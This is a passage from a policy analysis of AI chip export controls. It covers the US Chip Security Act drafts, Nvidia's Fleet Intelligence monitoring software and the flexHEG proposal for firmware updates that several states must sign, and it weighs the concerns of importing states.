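| Further mechanisms judged appropriate | Secretary must require them | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them |

The bill identifies the chips and computers it covers by their numbers on the US export control list. In the May text these are 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products, and any successor numbers. Commerce maintains that list, so it could change which chips the Act covers without another vote in Congress. The July draft also lets the Secretary limit coverage to products marketed for AI data centres.

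The May bill defines a "chip security mechanism" as almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical security feature. It requires every covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location before the chip is exported. The July draft makes clear that verification need not involve the chip itself. A company could use periodic audits at the customer's site or have a US-headquartered firm certify that it still controls the chips. Timed replies from the chip are another option, and the Secretary can accept other methods. The committee version keeps similar options.

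The change to the reporting duty matters more than the deadlines. The May bill requires a licence holder to tell BIS about credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or been tampered with. The committee version requires Commerce to write a rule under which BIS must be told whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. If the mechanism uses timed replies, a slow network or a lost connection could trigger a report. An innocent operator in Hanoi could generate many such reports, depending on what Commerce counts as a failure and how long it allows for repairs.

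The May bill comes closest to the importers' fears in its study of further mechanisms. The Secretary would have to examine ways to verify what work a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which covers slowing them down or switching them off. Within two years of finishing the study, the Secretary would have to require any mechanism judged appropriate, so new restrictions could arrive about three years after the bill became law. The study's purposes extend well beyond smuggling to any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considers appropriate.

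Later drafts are milder. The July text appears to strike both items from the study, though it keeps a catch-all for other methods. It also directs the Secretary to develop incentives, such as faster licensing for chips with the enhanced mechanisms. The committee version turns the Secretary's duty into an option and, by Rehman's count, might not produce any further requirement until about four years after enactment. But the May text was still the bill before Congress when the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025.

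Both 2025 texts add yearly reviews, which start no later than two years after enactment and continue for three more years. In each review, the Secretary assesses mechanisms developed in the past year and reports to Congress on whether to add them to the existing requirements or use them to replace old ones.

### Changing the terms later

Importing states have no vote at any of these stages. The Secretary of Commerce decides which further mechanisms are appropriate. The committee version adds consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy on the first requirement, and with the public on the reporting rule. A foreign government could perhaps comment, but Commerce wouldn't need its agreement.

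The yearly reviews end in a report and impose nothing themselves. They would still make revision routine, so an importer would have to assume that the terms of its next order might differ from those of its last.

The location requirement applies to chips already abroad only when somebody re-exports them to another foreign country or transfers them within a country. Under US export law, a transfer within a country means a change of user or use. A Malaysian operator that installed its chips before the deadline and keeps using them as before needn't add a mechanism. If it sells them to another Malaysian company, the requirement applies to the sale, and the chips might then need new software or an auditor.

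Under the May bill, the Secretary may also verify the location and ownership of a chip that has already left the United States, by whatever method seems appropriate. The Secretary may keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and may require licence holders to supply this information. These powers allow monitoring but do not oblige a foreign operator to install a firmware update, though a licence holder might put that duty into its own contracts to protect itself.

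Supporters answer fears of a remote shutdown by pointing to another clause. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The wording of the July draft is weaker. Under that draft, nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing" the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a limit on where the chip will work), or one that would undermine the chip's cybersecurity.

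This means that the Act would not order the Secretary to demand a kill switch. The Secretary might still be able to demand one under another power, and a designer could still add one voluntarily. An importer who wants a prohibition would need the Act to say, for example, that the Secretary "may not require" such a mechanism under this or any other law. The clause would still make it harder for a future Secretary to present a shutdown function as something Congress had asked for.

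### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, as the Congressional Budget Office's estimate confirms. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the House's record of the bill, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, shows a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The record up to June lists no later step for the separate House bill.

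The Senate companion bill also has support from both parties. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads it, and by February 2026 it had ten cosponsors, four of them Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, an unofficial summary.

Supporters then focused on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. They had tried this before, with an August 2025 amendment that set a one-year deadline. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga offered in late June 2026, the Secretary would instead begin on the day of enactment by assessing which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion. In July the Senate's main package of amendments to its own defence bill was set to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. Beijing objected within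 days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott's approval as the last that the negotiators needed and expected the text of the package within days. Faisal describes the Act as requiring location tracking *or* inventory monitoring, which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods.

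### The dispute with industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, has led the opposition. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The claim that location verification is infeasible is hard to defend. Developers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia H100s, and the checks would mostly use the chip's existing ability to prove its identity, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, also says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it. It is fairer to call location verification untested, because a demonstration on some chips doesn't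 show how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce. In response, CSET suggests a trial period in which companies use the methods they prefer before BIS decides whether to mandate any of them. The committee version of the bill leaves Commerce room to do that.

Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside servers, often within several layers of other companies' infrastructure, and a chip's location means little without that context. The bill doesn't require real-time tracking, since an occasional check or audit would satisfy it. But location does mean little without context, because a chip in Singapore can pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet. Lawmakers are trying to limit this kind of remote access through another of the three chip bills.

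Audits are also vulnerable to cheating. Rehman notes that the committee version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can have the right number of chips on the shelves that day. Audits are the most acceptable option for a secretive customer, but they may also be the easiest to evade.

Critics fear that mandatory location verification features will give attackers a new way in, and the May bill itself requires the Secretary to study this risk. Supporters reply that companies can choose audits, which suit air-gapped data centres, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that, at sites that do allow connections, a timed reply gives only a rough location and doesn't expose the data a chip is processing.

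The reply is convincing about the timed message, because the chip only signs a challenge. The larger risk may be the record that the Secretary could keep of every covered chip's location and user. Foreign intelligence services would badly want such a list, and an allied government might not want its military data centres on it. The July draft directs the Secretary to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but only when requiring enhanced mechanisms, so the instruction doesn't clearly protect the record.

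The industry association's other main objection is commercial. It warns that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same article describes a letter from companies that support the bill. One of them, GeoComply, called better location verification a straightforward win for American security and industry. GeoComply's business is checking the location of people who use streaming and betting services, so it has an interest in a new market for location checks.

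Neither side has shown how many sales exporters would lose under the Act. The direct expense to the government is small. The Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That estimate doesn't cover what exporters would spend to meet new licence conditions, or orders they might lose. The requirement applies to covered chips going to any foreign country, not only countries with a smuggling problem, so a buyer in France would face checks as well as one in Malaysia.

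The July draft does address lost sales. Each year the Secretary would compare foreign AI chips with American ones. If foreign chips threatened the Act's goals, the Secretary could issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. If that failed and enough foreign chips were still on the market, the Secretary could waive any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Importing states would have no say in this decision either, but they could influence it by buying chips from Huawei.

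## Nvidia's case against built-in controls, and its own monitoring software

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia argued that nobody should build remote controls into AI chips. In November 2026, it announced that some of its foreign customers would have to run software that reports where their chips are. These positions are consistent, because the software only observes and the customer installs it. But Nvidia's original argument relied heavily on customers' freedom to refuse, which the new requirement reduces.

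### The case against kill switches

On 31 July 2025, the day the Chinese regulator summoned it, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. It gave its reasons in an August blog post, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia was responding to Chinese officials' fears that its chips already had these functions, and also opposing some policymakers in Washington who wanted to require them.

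Nvidia's argument is mostly about security. A kill switch is a weakness the designer adds on purpose, so an attacker who learns how to trigger it doesn't have to find a flaw, and the same method may work on every chip of that model. Nvidia prefers defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that no single failure can bring down a system. It also lists uses of its GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. That list is broader than the proposals Nvidia is answering, since the Chip Security Act is aimed at high-end AI chips. Still, a hospital may well come to depend on an AI model that runs on those chips in a data centre.

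The strength of the argument depends on the kind of switch. If a chip stops when it receives a signed command, anyone who steals the key and can reach the chip can stop it. With an expiring licence, a thief who has the key could keep chips running but couldn't shut them down. But if an attack on the licensing authority blocked renewals for longer than a licence lasts, every chip that relied on the authority would stop, including those of customers who had broken no rule. With 90-day licences, some chips would stop the day after the attack and others would run for almost three months.

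Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to hold copies of the keys so that it could listen in when it had legal authority. Nvidia recalls that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that users lost confidence in it. The point about confidence applies well to exported AI chips, but the one about flaws applies less well. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, much as a smuggler might get around a chip's location check.

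In the post, Nvidia also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry hurried to fix, as evidence that everyone used to agree on removing vulnerabilities. But companies fixed those flaws partly by updating processors that customers already owned, through the same kind of channel that importing states now worry about.

Some supporters of kill switches compare them to the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone. Nvidia rejects the comparison because phone users control those features and can choose not to use them, whereas a switch built into a chip's hardware would be permanent and outside the user's control. Nvidia does not object to monitoring and patching software if customers know about it and consent.

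This distinction conflates where a control is located with who can remove it. The licensing firmware that Petrie proposed in 2024 is software, not hardwired, and the operator would know about it, but rollback protection could stop the operator from removing it. For an importing state, who can remove a control matters much more than where it is located.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that fit its own description of acceptable tools, an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for companies with large numbers of GPUs. It released the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, which is free, in May 2026.

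A small program called the agent runs on the customer's servers and sends data to a service that Nvidia hosts, as Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page explains. An administrator installs the agent, gets an access token from Nvidia's website and uses it to enrol each server. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the server then appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes. The agent reports:

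- the power use, temperature, clock speed and memory use of each GPU, and how busy it is
- errors and the results of health checks
- an inventory of the machine, including its driver, firmware and operating system versions
- on some chips, attestation evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.

According to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, the agent by default sends health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour and runs attestation once a day. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, and one server would send about half a million health reports in that time.

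None of this includes the customer's AI models or the data they process. But anyone who could read a year of it would know how many GPUs a company had, when it added more, and when it ran them at full capacity for weeks, which would suggest that it was training a large model.

Customers see their own machines on the dashboard. When a cloud provider rents machines to a tenant, both can use the service and each manages its own alerts, according to the release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all its customers and wants to use it to predict failures.

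Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence cannot alter or stop a chip because the agent only reads data. Customers can partly check this, since Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's code under an open-source licence. According to Nvidia's *Usage* page, they can also run the agent offline and have it write its data to a file, which lets them see exactly what it collects before connecting it to anything. Customers can learn from the code what data leaves the server, but not what Nvidia does with it afterwards or what the signed firmware inside the GPU can do.

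### How much a location report proves

The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report, compares its accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address, which usually gets the country right. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks on GPUs at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of 20 miles could hide a chip's move from Singapore to the data centres just across the strait in Malaysia, though it wouldn't matter much if the chip had gone to Shanghai.

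The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", each with a location. These are meant to represent a region or a data centre, but Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* page says customers may use the groups as they see fit. The operator supplies the zone's name when it enrols a machine. The zones help operators manage a large fleet, but they are weak evidence of where a machine is, since a smuggler could enter a false name.

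An auditor needs to know that a response came from a particular chip, which attestation can confirm. The agent sends the GPU's signed report to an Nvidia service, which compares it with the values the approved firmware should produce and returns a pass or fail.

When Nvidia released the product in May, it supported attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Owners of Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, could use the rest of the software. Without a signature from the chip itself, which would be hard to fake, Nvidia has to trust software on a server that the operator controls. A dishonest operator could modify the open-source agent to report GPUs that aren't there.

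Attestation is also meant to catch a dishonest operator and gives little protection against a dishonest chip designer. Nvidia issues the certificates, sets the expected values and reports whether a chip passes, so an importing state that distrusts Nvidia learns little from a pass.

While the tool was optional, operators could avoid all of this by declining to install the agent, switching off attestation or withdrawing a machine with one command. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted in December 2025 that the tool might be less useful against smuggling because it was opt-in. That seems right, since smugglers had no reason to opt in.

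### From option to requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that, to help combat smuggling and diversion, it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and they are usually smaller and more specialised than Amazon or Microsoft. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as the European Union plans to put in one of its gigafactories.

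Nvidia described the requirement in a single sentence, which leaves its scope unclear. "Non-US" could refer to a provider's headquarters or to the location of its data centres, so an American company that rents out chips in Malaysia might or might not have to comply. The sentence doesn't mention government data centres, companies that use their own chips without renting them out, or universities, one of the diversion routes that C4ADS identified.

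Nvidia gave no start date, as Voltgrid News noted, and the passage on the requirement sets no penalty for refusing.

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". That wording suggests that customers would give BIS evidence on request, and does not indicate that officials would monitor the machines directly.

Fleet Intelligence already had features that suit an audit. It can produce a digitally signed inventory report, so an auditor can tell whether anyone has edited it. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page, the report also records when each machine joined and left the service. Suppose a provider in Jakarta bought 8,000 GPUs, and its signed report lists 7,400 in use and shows that the machines holding the other 600 left the service in March. The auditor would know which GPUs to ask about but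 couldn't prove smuggling, since the provider might have retired or repaired them. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are where they should be.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report in November that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status with Nvidia. Refusing would probably hurt a provider commercially, because it would not have that status, but its installed chips would keep running.

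At least one of Nvidia's partners is willing to accept monitoring in exchange for access to chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin called the new US export rules "another hurdle" and worried that they could vilify a whole region. But he said the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help it get approved for GPUs there. This is a kind of consent, though a company that needs chips to stay in business isn't in a strong position to refuse.

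### Nvidia's private and public positions

The requirement also makes it harder for the chip industry to argue that location checks can't work, which its trade association suggested in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia had privately called the Chip Security Act's measures feasible. Nvidia did not comment when Newsroom America reported his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has publicly confirmed the conversation. But his account is plausible, because Nvidia had announced its own monitoring software three months before the association's statement. If true, the account wouldn't make Nvidia's August 2025 argument dishonest, because that argument was mainly against hidden controls and kill switches. Nvidia could also think a rule feasible and still not want it.

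Nvidia had strong reasons to act when it did. The Commerce Department had announced its licence requirement for five countries two weeks earlier, Congress was close to adding the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, and, as Martin reports, Nvidia faced heightened scrutiny over China's access to its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress that week. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported. Once Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens, it has less reason to resist all monitoring, and it may well prefer its own system to one that Congress prescribes.

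### New terms without new firmware

Nvidia changed its terms for foreign customers by announcing the change. It didn't need a new law, new firmware or the agreement of any importing state. In one respect its requirement could go further than the Chip Security Act, which would mostly not apply to chips already installed. Nvidia mentioned no exception for them, so its requirement may cover chips that customers bought when the software was optional or didn't yet exist.

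The software still meets part of the test Nvidia set in August 2025, because customers know about it, install it themselves and can remove it. But a foreign neocloud that removes it will now be breaking its supplier's rules. The software does not let Nvidia control the chips remotely, but Nvidia wants to know where they are.

This relates most directly to the importers' fears of surveillance and sudden changes of terms. An American company will hold a detailed record of a foreign provider's chips, and the provider had no say in when that became a condition of doing business.

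The episode isn't evidence that Nvidia can shut down chips remotely, because GPUs keep working if an operator deletes the agent. The agent can't stop a chip, but it is separate from the firmware that Nvidia signs, so its limits don't rule out other ways to stop one. For now, a provider that refuses Fleet Intelligence puts its next order at more risk than the chips it already has.

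## The case for rule changes that several states must approve

Nvidia could change its terms for foreign customers in November 2026 because nobody else had to agree. FlexHEG, a proposal to put a tamper-protected processor beside each AI chip, could make changes to the chip's rules depend on wider agreement. The chip would reject new firmware, no matter who wrote it, until several states had signed it. A designer could still set new conditions of sale, but neither the designer nor its home state, acting alone, could change the rules inside an installed chip.

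Petrie and Aarne sketch how a chip would count the signatures. Their companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), discusses which states should sign and what should happen when they disagree. It mainly considers an agreement between states on the dangers of advanced AI, under which chips might block the training of very large models that haven't passed safety checks.

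No state could abandon the agreement overnight, because none could change the rules alone. A state that makes its own AI chips could still leave by producing chips without the mechanism, but the others would have time to react. Importing states also have a reason to be interested, because the country that supplies their chips couldn't add restrictions later without the consent of other countries.

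### Counting signatures

The flexHEG processor stores a list of n authorised signers, a public key for each, and a number k, which is how many of them must sign an update. New firmware arrives with a bundle of signatures, each labelled with the name of a signer. The processor then follows these steps:

1. It computes a hash of the whole firmware file.
2. It takes a signature from the bundle and skips it if the named signer isn't on the list.
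3. It also skips the signature if it has already counted a valid one from the same signer.
4. It uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the hash. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to its count.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

Without the check for repeats, one state could pass an update alone by sending its own signature k times.

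Suppose seven states can sign updates and each update needs signatures from five of them (n = 7, k = 5). If four states sign and one of them sends its signature twice, the chip counts only four and rejects the update. If a fifth state signs, the chip accepts the update even if the other two object.

To find how many states can block an update, suppose that b of them refuse. At most n − b can then sign, and the update fails if that is less than k. The smallest group that can block it therefore has

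n − k + 1 = 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 members.

Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block an update at n − k, which is one too low. If an update needs five of seven votes, a state with two votes could refuse to sign and the other five could still pass it. The difference would matter in a negotiation, because a state might accept two votes believing they gave it a veto. A lost signing key has the same effect as a permanent refusal, so if three of the seven states lost their keys, nobody could update the chips again.

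States need not have equal votes, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a large multinational company might negotiate its own vote. The published algorithm counts each signer once, so a state with three votes would need three entries on the list, each with its own key.

### Unanimous approval and expiring updates

For a working system, Aarne and Petrie start from something stricter than five votes in seven. Their basic configuration has three parts:

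- Every approver must sign each rule change. The approvers would probably be a few major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer would load their public keys into the processor when it assembles the device.
- Each update expires after a period written into the update itself, such as three months. A clock on the device keeps track, and the chip locks down if the operator hasn't installed a newer update by then.
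- A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current update.

Aarne and Petrie want unanimity because a majority could turn the rules against one state. If five of seven approvers were enough to pass a rule, those five could slow down a type of chip, or an AI model, used mainly by one rival. They might do it over a political quarrel, or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. No known mechanism could guarantee that the rules stay neutral, so Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to insist on a veto anyway.

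Some states might also favor voting, because it would let a large majority overrule a state that was becoming too powerful. A state that didn't know whether it would one day be in the majority or be its target might accept the risk of being overruled.

Updates expire so that operators can't ignore new ones, just as expiring licences could force firmware updates on exported chips. In an agreement between states, voluntary updates would also let one state wait until the others had installed an update, and then be the only one still able to break the new rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about a month for the earliest firmware, when programmers are still finding bugs, and longer lifetimes once it is stable. If AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent revision, the approvers could shorten the lifetimes again.

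### Why an extension needs fewer signatures

Suppose the current rules expire on 31 March and the seven approvers can't agree on new ones. If an extension also needed all seven signatures, any approver could shut down every chip in the system by doing nothing, and could demand concessions in return for signing. A state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips would pose the greatest threat, because it could refuse to sign and keep its chips running while everyone else's locked down.

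If a majority is enough, four signatures keep the chips running under the old rules, and only a group of four can stop the chips. If the signers can't agree on a change, the old rules then stay in place.

Letting a single approver extend the current rules, an option Aarne and Petrie consider, would make it easier to evade a stricter update, even though it might seem safer still. Suppose all seven approve such an update after new evidence of danger. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. If extensions required a majority, that approver would need three accomplices, all of whom had just signed the stricter rules.

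Requiring a majority gives less protection when there are few approvers. With three approvers, two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If they refused, their own chips would lock down too, but a state with few chips would lose less. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this pressure if a group used it to demand more safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

They offer two other defences against secret extensions. Chips could attest to the firmware version they run, though a state could evade this by claiming that some of its chips were lost in transit and moving them to a secret data centre. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. How that would work still needs research.

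Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the power to halt everything as desirable. If AI development could threaten all of humanity, one could argue that it should continue only while every major power agrees. They think this power would be more workable if it applied only to chips used for AI research and development, while hospitals, banks and other users of finished models kept running under a more limited set of rights.

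### Small adjustments and large ones

Approvers could also set different thresholds for different kinds of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for changing a number within a fixed range.

For example, the firmware might limit how many chips an operator can link together without special permission, and let four of seven approvers set that limit anywhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Setting it outside that range would require the higher approval threshold. This would let approvers respond quickly to new evidence without reopening the whole agreement.

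The permitted range matters to an importing state. If the limit could fall to a single chip, four states could make a large data centre almost useless for training AI models and call it a small adjustment. Changing the range must therefore require as many signatures as changing the rest of the system.

### A licence that any one state can sign

The rules in a flexHEG system would normally be the same for everyone, so it would be hard to use them against one company. But whoever issues an operating licence can renew it for one operator and refuse another. Petrie and colleagues describe several ways to share this power. A chip might need signatures from all of a group of governments, from a majority, or from any one of them.

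Aarne and Petrie present the last option, in which any one signature is enough, as a protection against abuse. Stopping a chip would require every government in the group to refuse. Suppose a Malaysian operator's chips accept licences from the United States, China, the European Union or India. If the United States refuses to renew a licence, the operator can ask the European Union. The operator doesn't have to trust any of the four, as long as it thinks they're unlikely to act together.

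With seven states, the number of signatures needed for each decision determines how easily states can block it:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| New rules, if every approver must sign | 7 | 1 |
| New rules, if five of seven must sign | 5 | 3 |
| Extension of the current rules by a majority | 4 | 4 |
| Operating licence that any one state can sign | 1 | 7 |

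This kind of licence addresses the importers' fear of a shutdown better than any other part of the proposal. But it would be of little use for export controls, because a chip smuggled to China could run on a Chinese licence. It would also weaken another use of licences that Aarne and Petrie propose, which is to assure other states that chips reported lost have no licence. If any one signature is enough, a state that hid chips and claimed to have lost them could license them itself. Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that nobody has issued a licence than that somebody has.

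It could also conflict with compulsory updates. If each state could choose the minimum firmware version written into its licences, a friendly government could let an operator keep old firmware for years, even after every approver had signed a new rule. The states would need to agree on the minimum version and let any one state decide only on renewals.

Petrie and colleagues apply the same idea to location. A chip that works only near a trusted server could accept servers belonging to several states, so that no single state could disable it by switching off its own servers.

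### The baseline ruleset

Even when several states must sign a rule change, an operator could lose the use of its chips if the approvers disagreed and nobody extended the rules. Instead of locking down, a chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset, which sets a minimum level of permitted use that no later update can remove. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights.

Petrie and colleagues suggest it might protect two things. The first is small-scale computing of any kind. The flexHEG processor would confirm that the chip belonged to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, so that nobody could use the chip as part of a much larger cluster. The second is particular work that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a certain AI model with its safeguards in place. A hospital that relied on an approved model could then keep using it, whatever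 happened between the governments.

A generous baseline would make the voting rules much less dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think a separate procedure for extensions might be unnecessary if the baseline allowed most uses other than frontier research to continue. States might also accept majority voting more readily, since a state that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline. But a major power would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

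The right baseline is hard to set, because operators have little reason to accept new rules if it allows too much, and it is hardly better than a lockdown if it allows too little. An importing state would probably argue for a higher baseline than states worried about dangerous AI would accept.

Nobody can force operators to update the baseline, which makes it reassuring but also risky, because a bug or loophole stays in it unless they cooperate. A permanently approved model could also turn out to be dangerous years later. Aarne and Petrie expect the baseline to be technically very challenging in early versions of flexHEG, and think later versions could perhaps add it. The first importing states to buy such chips might therefore have to do without it.

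### Limits on future rules

A baseline protects some uses of a chip but doesn't limit what new rules can demand of other uses. David Dalrymple's original vision of flexHEG went further by having the rules restrict all later rules. These restrictions could, for example, prevent any update from requiring a chip to report to an authority.

Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Programmers would need a formal language for writing rules, and would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely in it. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that enforced the limits and that nobody could update, so they would have to write it almost perfectly the first time.

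Some limits on updates are hard to define. Importing states would most like a rule against updates that disadvantage particular countries. But a cap on very large clusters, for example, applies equally to everyone and still hurts the countries that have them. It's hard to see how a chip could distinguish a fair safety measure from an attack on a rival. The states that write the rules may also not want to restrict themselves.

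Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, a limit under which the rules can only become more permissive, would be easier. Nobody would need to write it into the firmware if updates were voluntary and old ones didn't expire, because operators would install only the updates that left them better off.

With a ratchet, a chip could never become more restricted than it was on the day of purchase, which would suit an importing state very well. But this is a serious drawback for safety, because governments usually want to start with light rules and tighten them if evidence of danger appears, and a ratchet would only let them loosen the rules. It would also let operators ignore a patch for a security flaw in the original firmware.

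Aarne and Petrie describe a situation where a ratchet might work. After a major AI accident, governments might agree that advanced AI was dangerous but disagree about how dangerous. They could start with chips that blocked all computing above a moderate size, then allow specific kinds of work as they learned more. But over time researchers would find ways to build dangerous systems with less computing power, and the original limit might become too high.

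### Who can change the list of signers

All these thresholds depend on the list of signers, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an update could change who must approve later updates and how many votes they need. The system needs some way to make these changes, since new states may join and a thief may steal a key. But the same ability could also let a group of states take control.

Suppose five of seven signing states approve an update that looks routine but cuts the list of signers to those five and lowers the approval threshold to three. The other two states now have no say. Three of the remaining five could then approve another update that names only themselves, giving three states control of a system that was meant to require approval from five.

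In a constitution, a clause that requires a two-thirds vote of parliament for amendments gives little protection if a simple majority can repeal that clause. Likewise, the rule for changing the signers must be at least as hard to change as anything it protects.

Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration largely achieves this, because no approver can lose its place without signing the update that removes it. The protection would fail if changing the list of approvers counted as one of the small adjustments that a majority can make. So any change to the list or the thresholds should need every approver's signature.

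The code that checks the signatures is also firmware, so if five states can replace the whole system, they can replace the check. To prevent that, either whole-system updates must also require every signature, or the check must sit in a layer that nobody can update. Unanimity is simpler, but it lets any one state block urgent repairs. A permanent layer would avoid that, but nobody could fix errors in it, and it could lock in the original signers for as long as the chip lasts.

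None of this helps if the original list is false. The manufacturer installs the keys at the factory, so importing states would also need a way to check how it set up the device.

### The costs of a veto

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring every approver to agree makes change slow, and that adding approvers makes it slower. This delay could be dangerous in a field that moves as quickly as AI.

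Under a unanimity rule, the most risk-tolerant approver also sets the level of safety for everyone, because a new restriction passes only if every approver thinks the danger justifies it. Suppose each of seven states is 90% likely to support a needed restriction and they decide independently. The chance that all seven agree is 0.9^7, or about 48%, while the chance that at least five agree is about 97%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how much more often a unanimity rule could block needed restrictions. An importing state that mostly fears unfair restrictions might still prefer unanimity.

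Most importing states probably wouldn't have their own veto. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be few and powerful, and suggest that smaller states could share one seat as a bloc. If ten states shared a seat and decided by majority, six could approve a rule that Malaysia, one of the ten, opposed. If all ten had to agree, each would have a veto, including Malaysia, but rule changes would be even slower.

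A veto can also protect a state that cheats. If a state finds a flaw that lets it escape the rules on its own chips, it can refuse to sign the update that fixes the flaw, while the other states remain bound. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make shared rules unacceptable to many important states.

They use a simple model to ask whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement. Keeping to it is worth 1 to each side. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth W, while losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe, then neither side gains by breaking it as long as

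W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds while p is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, p must be below about 56%. So the result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win, which nobody can measure. The model also treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe such as nuclear war, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic.

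Shared rules could raise p, because a state that secretly escaped them would have a head start over rivals whose chips were still restricted. If states only verified what the others were doing, they could drop their own limits as soon as they caught another state cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it addressed the dangers that led to it. Importing states might also prefer verification, since a chip that only reports can't restrict its operator.

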